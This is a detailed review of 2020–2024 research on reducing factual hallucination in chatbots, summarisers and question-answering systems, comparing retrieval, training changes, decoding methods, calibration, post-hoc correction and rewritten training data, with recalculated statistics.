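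Not every study found this drawback. Dinan and colleagues had people chat with their models and rate the conversation from 1 to 5. On familiar topics, their generative model scored 2.11 without Wikipedia and 2.92 with it. On unseen topics, it scored 2.54 without and 2.93 with. In Komeili and colleagues' live chats, raters found 69.9% of replies engaging without search and 81.4% with it. Shuster and colleagues' judges read single replies, while the raters in the other two studies talked to the bot. That may explain some of the disagreement, since a bot's lack of anything specific to contribute becomes more noticeable over several turns.

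Retrieval led the bot to make fewer false claims and more correct ones, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Shuster and colleagues' judges found correct information in only about a third of BART's replies, but in about 95% of those from RAG-Sequence and FiD-RAG with five documents.

### Live chats with a search engine

Komeili and colleagues named their collection of conversations with web search Wizard of the Internet. In each conversation, the apprentice played a character with a stated interest, such as a tennis fan whose favourite player is Rafael Nadal. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of BART to play the wizard, one that saw only the conversation and one that also used their search-engine method, with five pages from a live Bing search.

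Crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) then chatted with one of the bots for 15 messages, eight of them from the bot. After each bot message, they ticked whichever descriptions applied: consistent, engaging, knowledgeable, factually incorrect. The test therefore measured how factual the bot seemed to the person chatting with it.

| | BART alone | BART with Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated | 764 | 757 |
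| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |

The rates of 7.1% and 5.3% correspond to 54 incorrect replies without search and 40 with it. The difference is 1.8 points, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. A standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.15, meaning that if search made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time. This test understates the uncertainty because it treats the replies as independent, when they came from fewer than 100 conversations per bot and replies in the same conversation share a topic and a rater. Reliably detecting a true fall from 7.1% to 5.3% would have required about 2,800 independent replies from each bot.

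Komeili and colleagues count a result as statistically significant at *p* < 0.01. In a recalculation from the published percentages, the gains in consistency, engagement and knowledgeability meet that threshold, but the fall in incorrect replies does not. Their conclusion that search led to less factually incorrect information is therefore stronger than these ratings support.

Knowledge F1 hardly moved either, from 6.8 to 6.9 on the test conversations. One reason is that the model's queries succeeded only about 25% of the time in turning up a page the human wizard had used. Better queries alone would not have been enough, because even with the pages from the wizard's own searches, the generator scored 9.6 at best on the separate validation conversations. It scored 23.1 when given the exact sentences the wizard had selected, so most of the shortfall came from not finding the right sentence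 once it had the page. The generator also saw only the first 256 tokens of each page, which may have left the sentence out.

Komeili and colleagues raised Knowledge F1 by training the model part of the time to output the gold sentences themselves. With this extra task set to 75%, the score rose from 6.9 to 9.5, but overlap with the human replies fell from 17.9 to 11.4. The model drew more on its sources but sounded less like a person chatting. The researchers left this method out of the version that crowdworkers rated.

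### Why the two results differ

Sampling error does not explain the disagreement between these two small studies, because the ranges compatible with their results do not overlap. Komeili and colleagues' counts are compatible with anything from a halving of incorrect replies to a rise of about a tenth. Shuster and colleagues' figures, taking 100 replies per model, are compatible with a relative fall of 77% to 94%.

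The results without retrieval are more puzzling. Two versions of the same model, each fine-tuned to play a well-informed speaker, made false statements in 68.2% and 7.1% of their replies, almost a tenfold difference.

Part of the difference comes from the kind of conversation. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a good reply nearly always states a fact. Judges marked at least two thirds of BART's replies there incorrect, so at least that many must have made a factual claim. In the live chats, crowdworkers rated only 38.6% of BART's replies knowledgeable. BART often fell back on generic remarks, and a rater could not notice a factual error in a remark like "I love that show too."

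A rough correction is to count only the replies that contained a factual claim, assuming each was marked either knowledgeable or incorrect, but not both. BART alone was then wrong in about 16% of those replies (7.1 out of 45.7), and BART with Bing in about 10% (5.3 out of 51.8). This makes the benefit of search look somewhat larger, but 16% is still far below 68%.

Differences between the judges probably explain much of the rest. A researcher with the gold text and time to check will find a wrong year or a misattributed song, while a crowdworker in the middle of a chat ticks "factually incorrect" only after noticing an error. Fluent false statements, like those in GPT-3's biography of Kyunghyun Cho, are hard to spot for someone who doesn't know the subject.

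Missed errors would not shrink the relative benefit, though, if crowdworkers missed the same share from both bots. If they noticed one false statement in ten from each, an 88% fall would still look like an 88% fall. The benefit would shrink only if they were worse at noticing BART's false statements than those of the bot with search, or if they sometimes marked true statements as false. These false alarms have a large effect when the rates are this low. If crowdworkers wrongly marked four replies in every hundred from each bot, the real errors they caught fell from about three in a hundred to about one, a drop of more than half. Nobody measured the false alarms, so this is only a possibility.

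Retrieval may also really have helped less in the second study. Every gold sentence in Wizard of Wikipedia comes from Wikipedia, so the dataset suits a Wikipedia index. Web pages are messier, and the topics in Wizard of the Internet, such as a recent purchase or a favourite television show, are less encyclopedic. The gold text may also have favoured retrieval in the first study, because evaluators could easily approve a reply that repeated the gold sentence but would have to look up a true statement recalled from BART's weights. I don't think this could turn a small effect into one of 60 points, but it could have increased the effect.

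Shuster and colleagues' figures are better evidence about false statements than Komeili and colleagues' figures, which are more useful for learning what users notice, because Shuster and colleagues' judges could detect false statements.

### BlenderBot 2.0

Facebook put the search method into a public chatbot in July 2021. Facebook AI's announcement, *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), reports that hallucinations fell from 9.1% with the first BlenderBot to 3.0% with the new bot, which was also factually consistent 12% more often, though some hallucinations remain. The new bot also had a long-term memory of what it learned about each person it talked to.

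The *BlenderBot 2.0* project page on ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research, gives the ratings behind these figures. The announcement's figures for hallucinations come from the column headed "Factually Incorrect". Human judges again rated the bot's replies.

| Chatbot | Weights | Factually incorrect | Factually consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BlenderBot | 2.7 billion | 9.1% | 75.5% |
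| BlenderBot 2.0, searching the web | 2.7 billion | 3.0% | 84.9% |
| BlenderBot 2.0, choosing when to search | 2.7 billion | 6.0% | 79.1% |
| Smaller BlenderBot 2.0, searching the web | 400 million | 5.8% | 74.2% |

The 3.0% comes from a setting in which the bot always used web search. In the other setting, the same bot chose at each turn whether to search the web, search its memory or do neither, and its rate was 6.0%. Only this second setting combined the abilities advertised in the announcement, and its rate was about a third lower than the first BlenderBot's, compared with two thirds lower in the web-search setting. The "12% more often" is also a relative figure from the web-search setting: 84.9 is 12% higher than 75.5, a difference of 9.4 points.

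The two BlenderBots differ in more than retrieval. The second was also trained on Wizard of the Internet and on new conversations that spanned several sessions, and either could have changed how often it made factual claims. The two settings of the larger BlenderBot 2.0 make a cleaner comparison because they use the same weights. If raters judged about 750 replies in each setting, as in Komeili and colleagues' study, the difference between 6.0% and 3.0% would be larger than sampling error. That suggests that search itself prevented some false statements, and that the bot did not reliably search when it needed to.

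The smaller bot's 5.8% is close to the 5.3% that Komeili and colleagues found for a model of the same size. Live raters seem to give this kind of system low figures fairly consistently, whatever the true rate is.

### All the models learned from a speaker who supplies facts

Shuster and colleagues trained BART alone and the retrieval models on the same replies, which people had written with Wikipedia open. This was reasonable training for the retrieval models, which could learn to base a reply on text they were given. BART alone was given only the conversation and the reply. To predict the reply well, it had to produce specific names, dates and numbers without access to their source, and it got no training in detecting that it lacked one.

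The 68.2% rate comes from a model whose developers had fine-tuned it to sound like someone with an encyclopedia, but which had no encyclopedia to consult. The comparison is still a fair test of retrieval, because the training replies were the same with and without it. But the fine-tuning may have raised the rate of false statements without retrieval, and so made the reduction larger. The same objection applies to Wizard of the Internet, where wizards usually drew on their search results.

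Neither study measured abstention, meaning how often a bot admitted that it didn't know something. If a bot had said it didn't know much about a singer, the judges would not have marked the reply incorrect, but the results would not have distinguished it from any other reply without a false statement. The training data contained a few such admissions. For example, the wizard who mentioned mountain rescues later tells the lifeguard, "that's about the extent of my knowledge". But wizards seldom needed to admit this, because they had dozens of Wikipedia sentences on the screen at every turn.

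A third version of BART would have helped to separate the two hypotheses. It would have had no retrieval and been fine-tuned on conversations in which the informed speaker admits ignorance when the answer isn't available. If its rate of false statements had stayed near 68%, missing text would seem to cause most of them. If the rate had dropped to, for example, 20%, many of the false statements that retrieval appeared to prevent would have come from a habit learned in fine-tuning.

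## Was retrieval the main remedy at the time?

Retrieval was probably the main remedy for chatbots and question-answering systems, but not for summarisation or translation. Between 2020 and mid-2022, researchers also tried larger models, new training losses, less random ways of choosing words, automatic correction, and wording that signals doubt. Several of these changed how models were trained, before RLHF became the usual way to make a chatbot.

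### Remedies by field

The survey by Ji and colleagues sorts remedies into changes to the data and changes to the model, its training or how it generates text. Retrieval falls under data because it adds information to the input. Researchers favoured different remedies depending largely on what text the model already had.

| Field | What the model starts from | Typical remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | The article | Training against deliberately falsified summaries; correcting a draft |
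| Translation | The sentence to translate | Removing mismatched sentence pairs; ignoring the loss on words that look hallucinated |
| Describing tables | The table | Cleaner example descriptions; planning the content before writing |
| Open-domain dialogue | The conversation, sometimes with a passage | Retrieval; steering replies towards the passage; correcting replies |
| Question answering | The question | Retrieval; better use of the retrieved documents |

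A summariser already has the article, so fetching more documents does little to stop it misreporting that article. A few summarisation researchers added outside knowledge, for example from Wikipedia, but most worked on the model or its training. Question-answering systems normally searched an outside source, and researchers first looked for more reliable sources and later for generators that made better use of the search results.

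The survey's table lists nine works on remedies for hallucination in dialogue, and only the one by Shuster and colleagues retrieves documents. That count understates retrieval's importance, because the table leaves out Komeili and colleagues' search-engine study and includes work on booking systems, which have a database to draw on. But the table shows that researchers were pursuing many other ideas.

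### Training text with unsupported facts

One group of remedies addressed faults in the training text. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 news headlines from a standard summarisation dataset and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would see. One headline said that a Microsoft upgrade would reach businesses on Thursday, though the text gave no day. Training a model to predict such headlines teaches it to make up such details.

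The usual training loss makes this worse because it has no upper limit. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of human headlines perfectly and gives the other 10%, which contain invented facts, a probability of zero. If the best possible judge saw one headline that was equally likely to come from the model or a person, it would name the source correctly only 55% of the time. Yet the model's loss would be infinite, because −log 0 is infinite. Training therefore pushes the model to give invented facts some probability.

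Kang and Hashimoto's remedy, loss truncation, skips the examples with the highest loss. The model first trains on all the examples to learn to write fluently. The software then tracks the losses of the last 10,000 examples and sets the loss to zero for any example in a chosen top share, such as the top 10%. This works if unsupported headlines are harder to predict. In their sample, unsupported headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text.

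Summaries from the resulting model got higher ratings for factual accuracy than those from the comparison models, and similar ratings to headlines written by people. Human headlines are an imperfect standard because many of them contained unsupported facts. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) also found that clean and noisy examples can differ only marginally in loss, which makes it hard to use loss to decide which examples to skip.

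Unlikelihood training penalises unwanted output by adding −log(1 − *p*) to the loss for each token the developer has marked as bad, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.9. To use this method against hallucination, someone has to identify false statements for the model to train on. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) suggested using unlikelihood training on chatbot replies whose confidence does not match their correctness, but left the experiment to future work.

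Control tokens keep the flawed examples but label them. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) applied them to Wizard of Wikipedia, where the human wizards often mixed facts with chat about themselves. In the training data, 44% of the wizards' replies were in the first person, and an automatic classifier labeled only 23% of all the replies as following from the Wikipedia text the wizard had selected. Keeping only the well-supported replies would have discarded most of the data.

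Rashkin and colleagues put three labels in front of each training example, showing whether the human reply used first-person words such as "I" or "my", whether a high, medium or low share of its words appeared in the source passage, and whether a classifier judged that the reply followed from that passage. The model learned what kind of reply goes with each label. When it generated replies, the researchers always set the labels to no first person, high overlap and supported. Human raters found these replies more faithful to the passage than those of the same model without labels. The method assumes that someone has already found the right passage, so it supplements retrieval.

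Some researchers had also used reinforcement learning without human ratings to reduce hallucination. Ji and colleagues describe a summariser whose reward depended partly on how well a question-answering model could answer questions from its summary alone. Software generated the questions from a human-written summary.

### Did larger models make fewer false statements?

Whether retrieval was the main remedy depended on the kind of statement. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had models continue a given sentence, then counted the names, dates and other named entities in the continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For the model with 126 million weights, 63.7% of the entities were missing from the article, compared with 33.3% for the model with 530 billion. This measure only approximates factuality,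 because an article can omit true details.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many about common misconceptions, gave the opposite result. Larger models tended to be less truthful because they were better at reproducing falsehoods that people write on the web. Lee and colleagues suggest that size helps a model recall specific facts but not avoid misconceptions. Even at a size few developers could afford, a third of the entities were still unsupported.

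A larger generator did not make better use of retrieved text either. Shuster and colleagues added the same kind of retrieval to three sizes of BlenderBot and measured Knowledge F1, the overlap between a model's response and the gold knowledge.

| BlenderBot with retrieval | Knowledge F1, familiar topics | Knowledge F1, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million weights | 23.9 | 21.3 |
| 400 million | 23.2 | 20.5 |
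| 3 billion | 20.2 | 18.7 |

The researchers hypothesize that the largest model relied on its conversational fluency at the expense of the documents. It may instead have used true facts recalled from its weights, so the fall in its score does not show that it made more false statements. The pattern also did not hold for every generator, since T5 scored about the same with 220 million weights as with 770 million. Still, these results give no reason to expect that a larger model would have made retrieval work better.

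### Choosing words less randomly

A decoding method turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value *p*, often 0.9. This makes the text more varied, but it can also produce the wrong year when the right one was more probable.

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) measured how often GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, hallucinated under different decoding methods after fine-tuning on conversations about films, books and similar topics. They supplied the relevant facts with each conversation and had people check 300 replies per decoding method for faithfulness to those facts. About 21% of replies contained a hallucination with greedy decoding, compared with about 40% when the model sampled from the 20 most probable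 tokens. Because the model and the facts were the same in both cases, much of the hallucination came from how words were picked.

Lee and colleagues reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is a" few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, shrinks the set of candidates as the sentence goes on:

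*p*ₜ = max( *ω*, *p* × *λ*ᵗ⁻¹ ).

Here *t* is the token's position in the sentence, *λ* sets how fast the value falls, and *ω* is its minimum. With *p* and *λ* both at 0.9 and *ω* at 0.3, the value is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth on. It returns to 0.9 at the start of the next sentence. The results below are for a model with 1.3 billion weights.

| Decoding | Entities missing from the article | Diversity score | Repetition |
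|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

The new method is nearly as accurate as greedy decoding and produces far less repetition, though its text is less varied than with ordinary nucleus sampling. Even greedy decoding leaves about 40% of entities unsupported, so most of the problem lies in the model's probabilities.

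Lee and colleagues therefore changed the training as well. They avoided retrieval because of its added complexity and cost, and first tried training the model further on Wikipedia. This didn't help. With ordinary nucleus sampling, 52.5% of entities were unsupported, compared with 52.4% before. They then put the article's title in front of every sentence, so that a sentence beginning "He previously served as a U.S. senator" carried Barack Obama's name. They also ignored the loss on the first half of each sentence, so that training concentrated on the part where the facts usually come. With both changes, the share of unsupported entities fell to 31.6%.

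This is some of the clearest early evidence for the training hypothesis. The model had no documents to consult when it wrote, and extra training on the same encyclopedia had not helped until the researchers changed its format and the loss. Adding the title alone had a mixed effect. With factual-nucleus sampling, it reduced unsupported entities from 42.1% to 27.6%. But the share of continuations that a classifier judged to follow from Wikipedia also fell, from 10.1% to 8.7%, and rose to 17.4% only when the researchers added the new loss.

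### Correcting a reply after writing it

Neural Path Hunter edits a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples such as "*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl". One network, the critic, marks names in the reply that look wrong. A second network works out what kind of name should replace each one and searches the graph's entries near the current topic for the best match. In one conversation about Dahl, GPT-2's reply listed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* among his other books. The system replaced these with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

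To train the critic, Dziri and colleagues introduced errors into correct replies. They replaced a name with another of the same type, or swapped the subject and object, so that a reply might say a book wrote its author. In a test on real replies, 83% of what the critic flagged was in fact wrong, but it found only 61% of the errors.

Human judges then checked 200 GPT-2 replies that the critic had flagged, and found hallucinations in 97.5% of them before correction and 56.5% afterwards. The effect on all hallucinated replies would be smaller, because the system cannot repair errors that the critic misses. If the critic found 61% of hallucinated replies, the system would fix only about a quarter of them. The system also depends on a graph that covers the topic. Looking up names in that graph is itself a kind of retrieval, done after the model writes instead of before.

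### Admitting doubt

Mielke and colleagues wanted a chatbot's wording to match its chance of being right, which they called linguistic calibration, rather than to make it more accurate. They asked the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot quiz questions from TriviaQA without giving it any documents to consult. It got 4.8% right but answered about 29% confidently, and only about one in seven of those confident answers was correct. They used the version that people had rated most engaging, which had to write at least 20 tokens and so could not simply reply "I don't know".

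In their system, a small network called the calibrator uses BlenderBot's internal activity for the question and answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained the calibrator on 50,000 questions with known answers. A fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot then rewrites the answer, using a control token to make it sound confident if the estimate is above 0.375 and doubtful otherwise.

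| 3,793 test questions | Original BlenderBot | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of these that were right | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| All answers that were right | 4.8% | 5.1% |

Confident wrong answers fell by 95%, from about 917 to 44, and confident right answers fell from about 145 to 28. The bot became much less misleading, mainly by hedging nearly everything, which is reasonable when about 95% of its answers are wrong.

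A hedged reply can still contain a false statement. When asked what kind of animal a frogmouth is, the calibrated bot said it wasn't sure but thought the frogmouth, which is a bird, was a freshwater fish. Judges who counted factual errors, as those in Shuster and colleagues' study did, could still have marked that reply wrong.

Still, the experiment shows that a system could predict many of BlenderBot's errors without looking anything up. A separate network given only the words of the question and answer predicted errors almost as well, perhaps because some kinds of question, such as those starting with "Who", were harder for the bot. The bot's weights therefore may not have held information about which questions it could answer correctly. For a developer, the source of the signal matters less than the fact that ordinary training had not led the bot to use it.

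### How far the claim holds

Retrieval has the best evidence of reducing false statements in open-domain conversation, which comes from a test by Shuster and colleagues. But the percentages in these studies cannot be used to rank the remedies, because the studies did not compare all of them on the same conversations and measured different things. Rashkin and colleagues measured faithfulness to a passage, Dziri and colleagues faithfulness to a graph, Lee and colleagues entities missing from an article, and Mielke and colleagues the accuracy of confident answers.

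The stronger argument for retrieval is that it can supply a fact the model lacks, such as Tom Brady's new team, which no training loss or decoding method can do. Control tokens and Neural Path Hunter also need outside evidence, so the developer of an open-domain chatbot would want retrieval first and could add those methods later. Retrieval mattered little for a summariser that already had its article.

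Researchers worked on retrieval and training remedies during the same period. Kang and Hashimoto published loss truncation in April 2020, the month Facebook released the first BlenderBot. Mielke and colleagues published their calibration paper that December, before both of Facebook's 2021 studies of retrieval in conversation. Some people worked on both approaches. Emily Dinan, for example, co-wrote the calibration paper and was the first author of *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Most of these training remedies relied on automatic signals, such as a high loss, a list of pronouns or a classifier's output, rather than on people's judgements of the model's own answers.

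## Why did models misstate facts with the right text in front of them?

A system with retrieval can fail to find the right text, or find it and fail to use it correctly. Better search prevents only the first kind of failure. The second may happen because the model was trained on examples that did not match their sources, because it relies on what it learned in training over the passage, or because it misreads the passage. These errors are easy to see in summarisation, because the model is always given the source.

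### Summaries that add to the article

Maynez and colleagues studied 500 articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the introductory sentence the journalist wrote for each. Models learn to write that sentence from the rest of the article. Three annotators marked the words that the article did not support, both in the models' summaries and in the journalists' own sentences, so the study measured faithfulness. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word.

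| Who wrote the summary | Any hallucination | Intrinsic (misstates the article) | Extrinsic (adds to it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that can copy words from the article | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% |
| Network that also takes in the article's topics | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% |
| Network built like BERT, trained from scratch | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% |
| The same network, starting from BERT's weights | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% |
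| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% |

The journalists added unsupported details about as often as the models did. They knew the background to their stories and put some of it in the opening sentence. The researchers presumed these additions were true and did not check them, but most of the models' additions were false. A model trained on such sentences learns to add details of its own, as happened with Kang and Hashimoto's headlines.

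Imitation explains less of the intrinsic errors, which the models made more than twice as often as the journalists. Starting from BERT's weights helped a little. Of that model's summaries, 34.7% were faithful, or at least true, compared with 25% to 27% for the other models.

XSum is a hard test because a model can rarely copy a suitable sentence from the article. According to *FEQA* (2020), summarisers that copy whole sentences are largely faithful, and errors become more frequent as summaries share fewer words with the source. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the amount of copying and found that factuality, as judged by people, generally fell as the models rephrased more. The rate depended on the training data, among other things. A longer summary that copies more could well contain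 fewer errors, although Maynez and colleagues expected longer summaries to be even harder.

### Swapping in random passages

A model may also ignore its documents altogether. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested this with questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as why almost all boats are white. Their system, which led the task's public leaderboard, retrieved seven Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a paragraph-length answer from them. They then ran the same trained system with random Wikipedia paragraphs instead.

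The answers were hardly worse when the system was given random paragraphs instead of retrieved ones. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human answers, was 24.4 with the retrieved paragraphs and 24.2 with the random ones. Volunteers preferred the answer based on retrieved paragraphs 40% of the time and the one based on random paragraphs 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. When the system chose its words more randomly, they slightly preferred the answers based on random paragraphs, by 37% to 31%. The automatic scores followed the same pattern on questions where the retriever had found the right document, so better search would not have solved the problem.

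ROUGE-L is weak evidence because simply repeating the question five times scored 20.0, higher than RAG's 16.1. The human comparisons are better evidence, but the volunteers were choosing the more relevant answer, and most were computer science students who found correctness hard to judge. The experiment therefore shows that this generator made little use of its documents, but not how many false statements the documents could have prevented.

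Krishna and colleagues offer two explanations. The human answers had little in common with the retrieved paragraphs, so the paragraphs did little to help a model predict the answers. Also, at least 81% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the model could rely on answers it had already learned. In both cases, using the retrieved text does little to reduce the ordinary training loss. Lewis and colleagues had seen something similar when their generator learned to ignore documents while writing stories.

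### When memory and passage disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) ruled out retrieval failure by giving the model the gold passage with the answer changed. For a question about whom the US fought in World War I, they altered the passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. A model answers "Taiwan" if it follows the passage and "Germany" if it relies on memory.

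They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and defined

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers).

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50, and something else to 30. Its memorisation ratio is 20/70, or about 29%.

The main tests used T5 models trained to answer from a passage found by DPR. A T5 trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the test set, and rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. A T5 trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original up to 75% of the time. The remaining answers matched neither. For example, when the passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "the crazy chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird". Clumsy substitutions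 probably caused some of these failures, since human graders picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages they checked, compared with 91% of the originals.

Larger models relied on memory more. As T5 grew from 60 million weights to 11 billion, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had appeared in training. Poor retrieval during training also raised the ratio. A model trained with many irrelevant passages can learn to rely on passages less, even when they are correct.

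Longpre and colleagues then added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer, so that memory alone would fail.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio, before and after | Accuracy on unaltered passages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New, with answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New, with unseen answers | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
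| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The test passages were the same before and after, so the improvement came from training. The low starting ratio for unseen answers suggests that the competing memories came mostly from the fine-tuning questions rather than from T5's original training text.

This experiment measures faithfulness to the passage, so a model can fail it by answering "Germany" even though that answer is true. In practice, following the passage matters when it is newer than the model's training data. REALM failed to do this when it continued to name Thatcher as prime minister. However, a model that has learned to follow its passages will also repeat their mistakes.

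### How often did the wizards follow their sources?

Shuster and colleagues trained their chatbots on the wizards' replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* that two linguists compared 200 of those replies with the sentence the wizard had selected for each, and found 62% wholly or partly unsupported.

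The researchers then trained three models on the dataset and had the same linguists judge 200 replies from each. The models were GPT-2; DoHA, a version of BART that processes the passage and the conversation separately; and GPT-2 with Rashkin and colleagues' control tokens, set for supported, impersonal replies. Every model had the relevant passage when it generated its replies.

| Replies from | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total unsupported | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
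|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-2 with control tokens | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

The remaining replies were generic, such as "Sounds good".

Dziri and colleagues counted a reply as hallucinated if any part of it went beyond the selected sentence, even if that part was true, so these percentages are not rates of false statements. They also counted opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which were the main content of about half of the hallucinated human replies. A wizard who drew on another of the dozens of Wikipedia sentences on the screen would have counted as hallucinating too. DoHA's 68.5% happens to be close to the 68.2% that Shuster and colleagues found for BART without retrieval, but Shuster's judges counted factual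 errors.

Personal talk does cause a problem when a model imitates it, though. In one conversation, the wizard answers a question about surfing with "I absolutely love to surf", which may be true of the wizard but is false when a chatbot says it.

GPT-2's rate of unsupported replies was 19 points above the human rate, more than sampling error would explain with 200 replies on each side. DoHA's was 6.5 points above, which is within the margin of error of about 9 points. The human rate is also uncertain, because crowdworkers who labelled 4,000 of the wizards' replies found 74.4% unsupported. By that figure, DoHA gave unsupported replies no more often than the wizards did.

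The researchers suggest several reasons why a model might do worse than its training data. One is that the model always continues a human's words during training but continues its own in use, so an early departure from the source can lead to more. They also suspect that randomness in decoding contributes, but they did not test these explanations separately.

Control tokens cut the unsupported share by more than half compared with plain GPT-2, but 42% of the replies were supported and uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts of the passage, or all of it, whether or not that suited the conversation. Only 19.5% were both supported and cooperative, a smaller share than the wizards achieved.

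### Rewriting the training replies

If models stray from their sources because they imitate people who do, better training examples should help. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) hired ten trained crowdworkers to edit 5,649 of the *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations. The workers replaced whatever the selected sentence did not support with supported information, in their own words. If the sentence did not answer the question, they had to acknowledge this in the new reply and offer something relevant. For example, they replaced the surfing enthusiast's reply with one from a bot that says it cannot surf, then explains how surfers ride waves.

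The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, other workers found 94.4% faithful. The researchers then trained T5 separately on the original and edited conversations, and three people judged each of 200 replies per model. All the models received the same kind of passage, and the judges used the same standard of faithfulness.

| Training replies | Method | Unsupported replies | Engagingness of faithful replies (1–4) |
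|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8% | 1.72 |
| Original | Control tokens | 44.2% | 1.33 |
| Original | Loss truncation | 42.5% | 1.83 |
| Rewritten | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.2% | 2.33 |
| Rewritten | Contrastive loss | 19.9% | 2.60 |

The contrastive loss has the same form as the one used to train DPR. It rewards the model for scoring a faithful reply above unfaithful ones.

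Training the same model on rewritten replies more than halved the unsupported share of its output. The model had the same text to work from, so missing information can't explain the difference. Rewriting also worked better than control tokens and loss truncation, two remedies that earlier studies had not compared on these conversations. However, some of the improvement came from removing invented personal details, such as a claim to be a nurse from a model trained on the original replies. The study doesn't report how much the rate of false claims about the world fell.

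The new training also taught the model to admit when it couldn't answer a question. The version with contrastive loss handled 83.2% of unanswerable questions properly, compared with 33.3% for the loss-truncation model trained on the original replies. The benefit carried over to TopicalChat, a dataset in which two people chat about assorted articles. There, 41.0% of replies from a model trained on FaithDial were unsupported, compared with 71.4% from one trained on TopicalChat itself.

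An automatic critic put the unsupported share for the contrastive model at 1.4%, far below the 19.9% that people found. Dziri and colleagues had trained the critic on the same edits, so it may have learned to recognise the style of the rewritten replies as well as their faithfulness.

### Finding the law and reading it

Commercial systems with retrieval show both kinds of failure. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three legal research tools whose makers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly in advance so that they could not pick questions to suit the result, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, which covers both factuality and a form of faithfulness.

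| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete answers, including refusals | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

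The causes overlap, so the last three rows don't add up to 100%.

In one case of poor retrieval, Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, and relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. In other cases the tools had the right text. Westlaw's tool cited a decision about the online game *Second Life* and attributed recognition of players' intellectual property to the court, but the passage was describing the defendant's announcement. Ask Practical Law AI answered that courts still apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, but cited three articles that discuss the reversal of that standard, one of them with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

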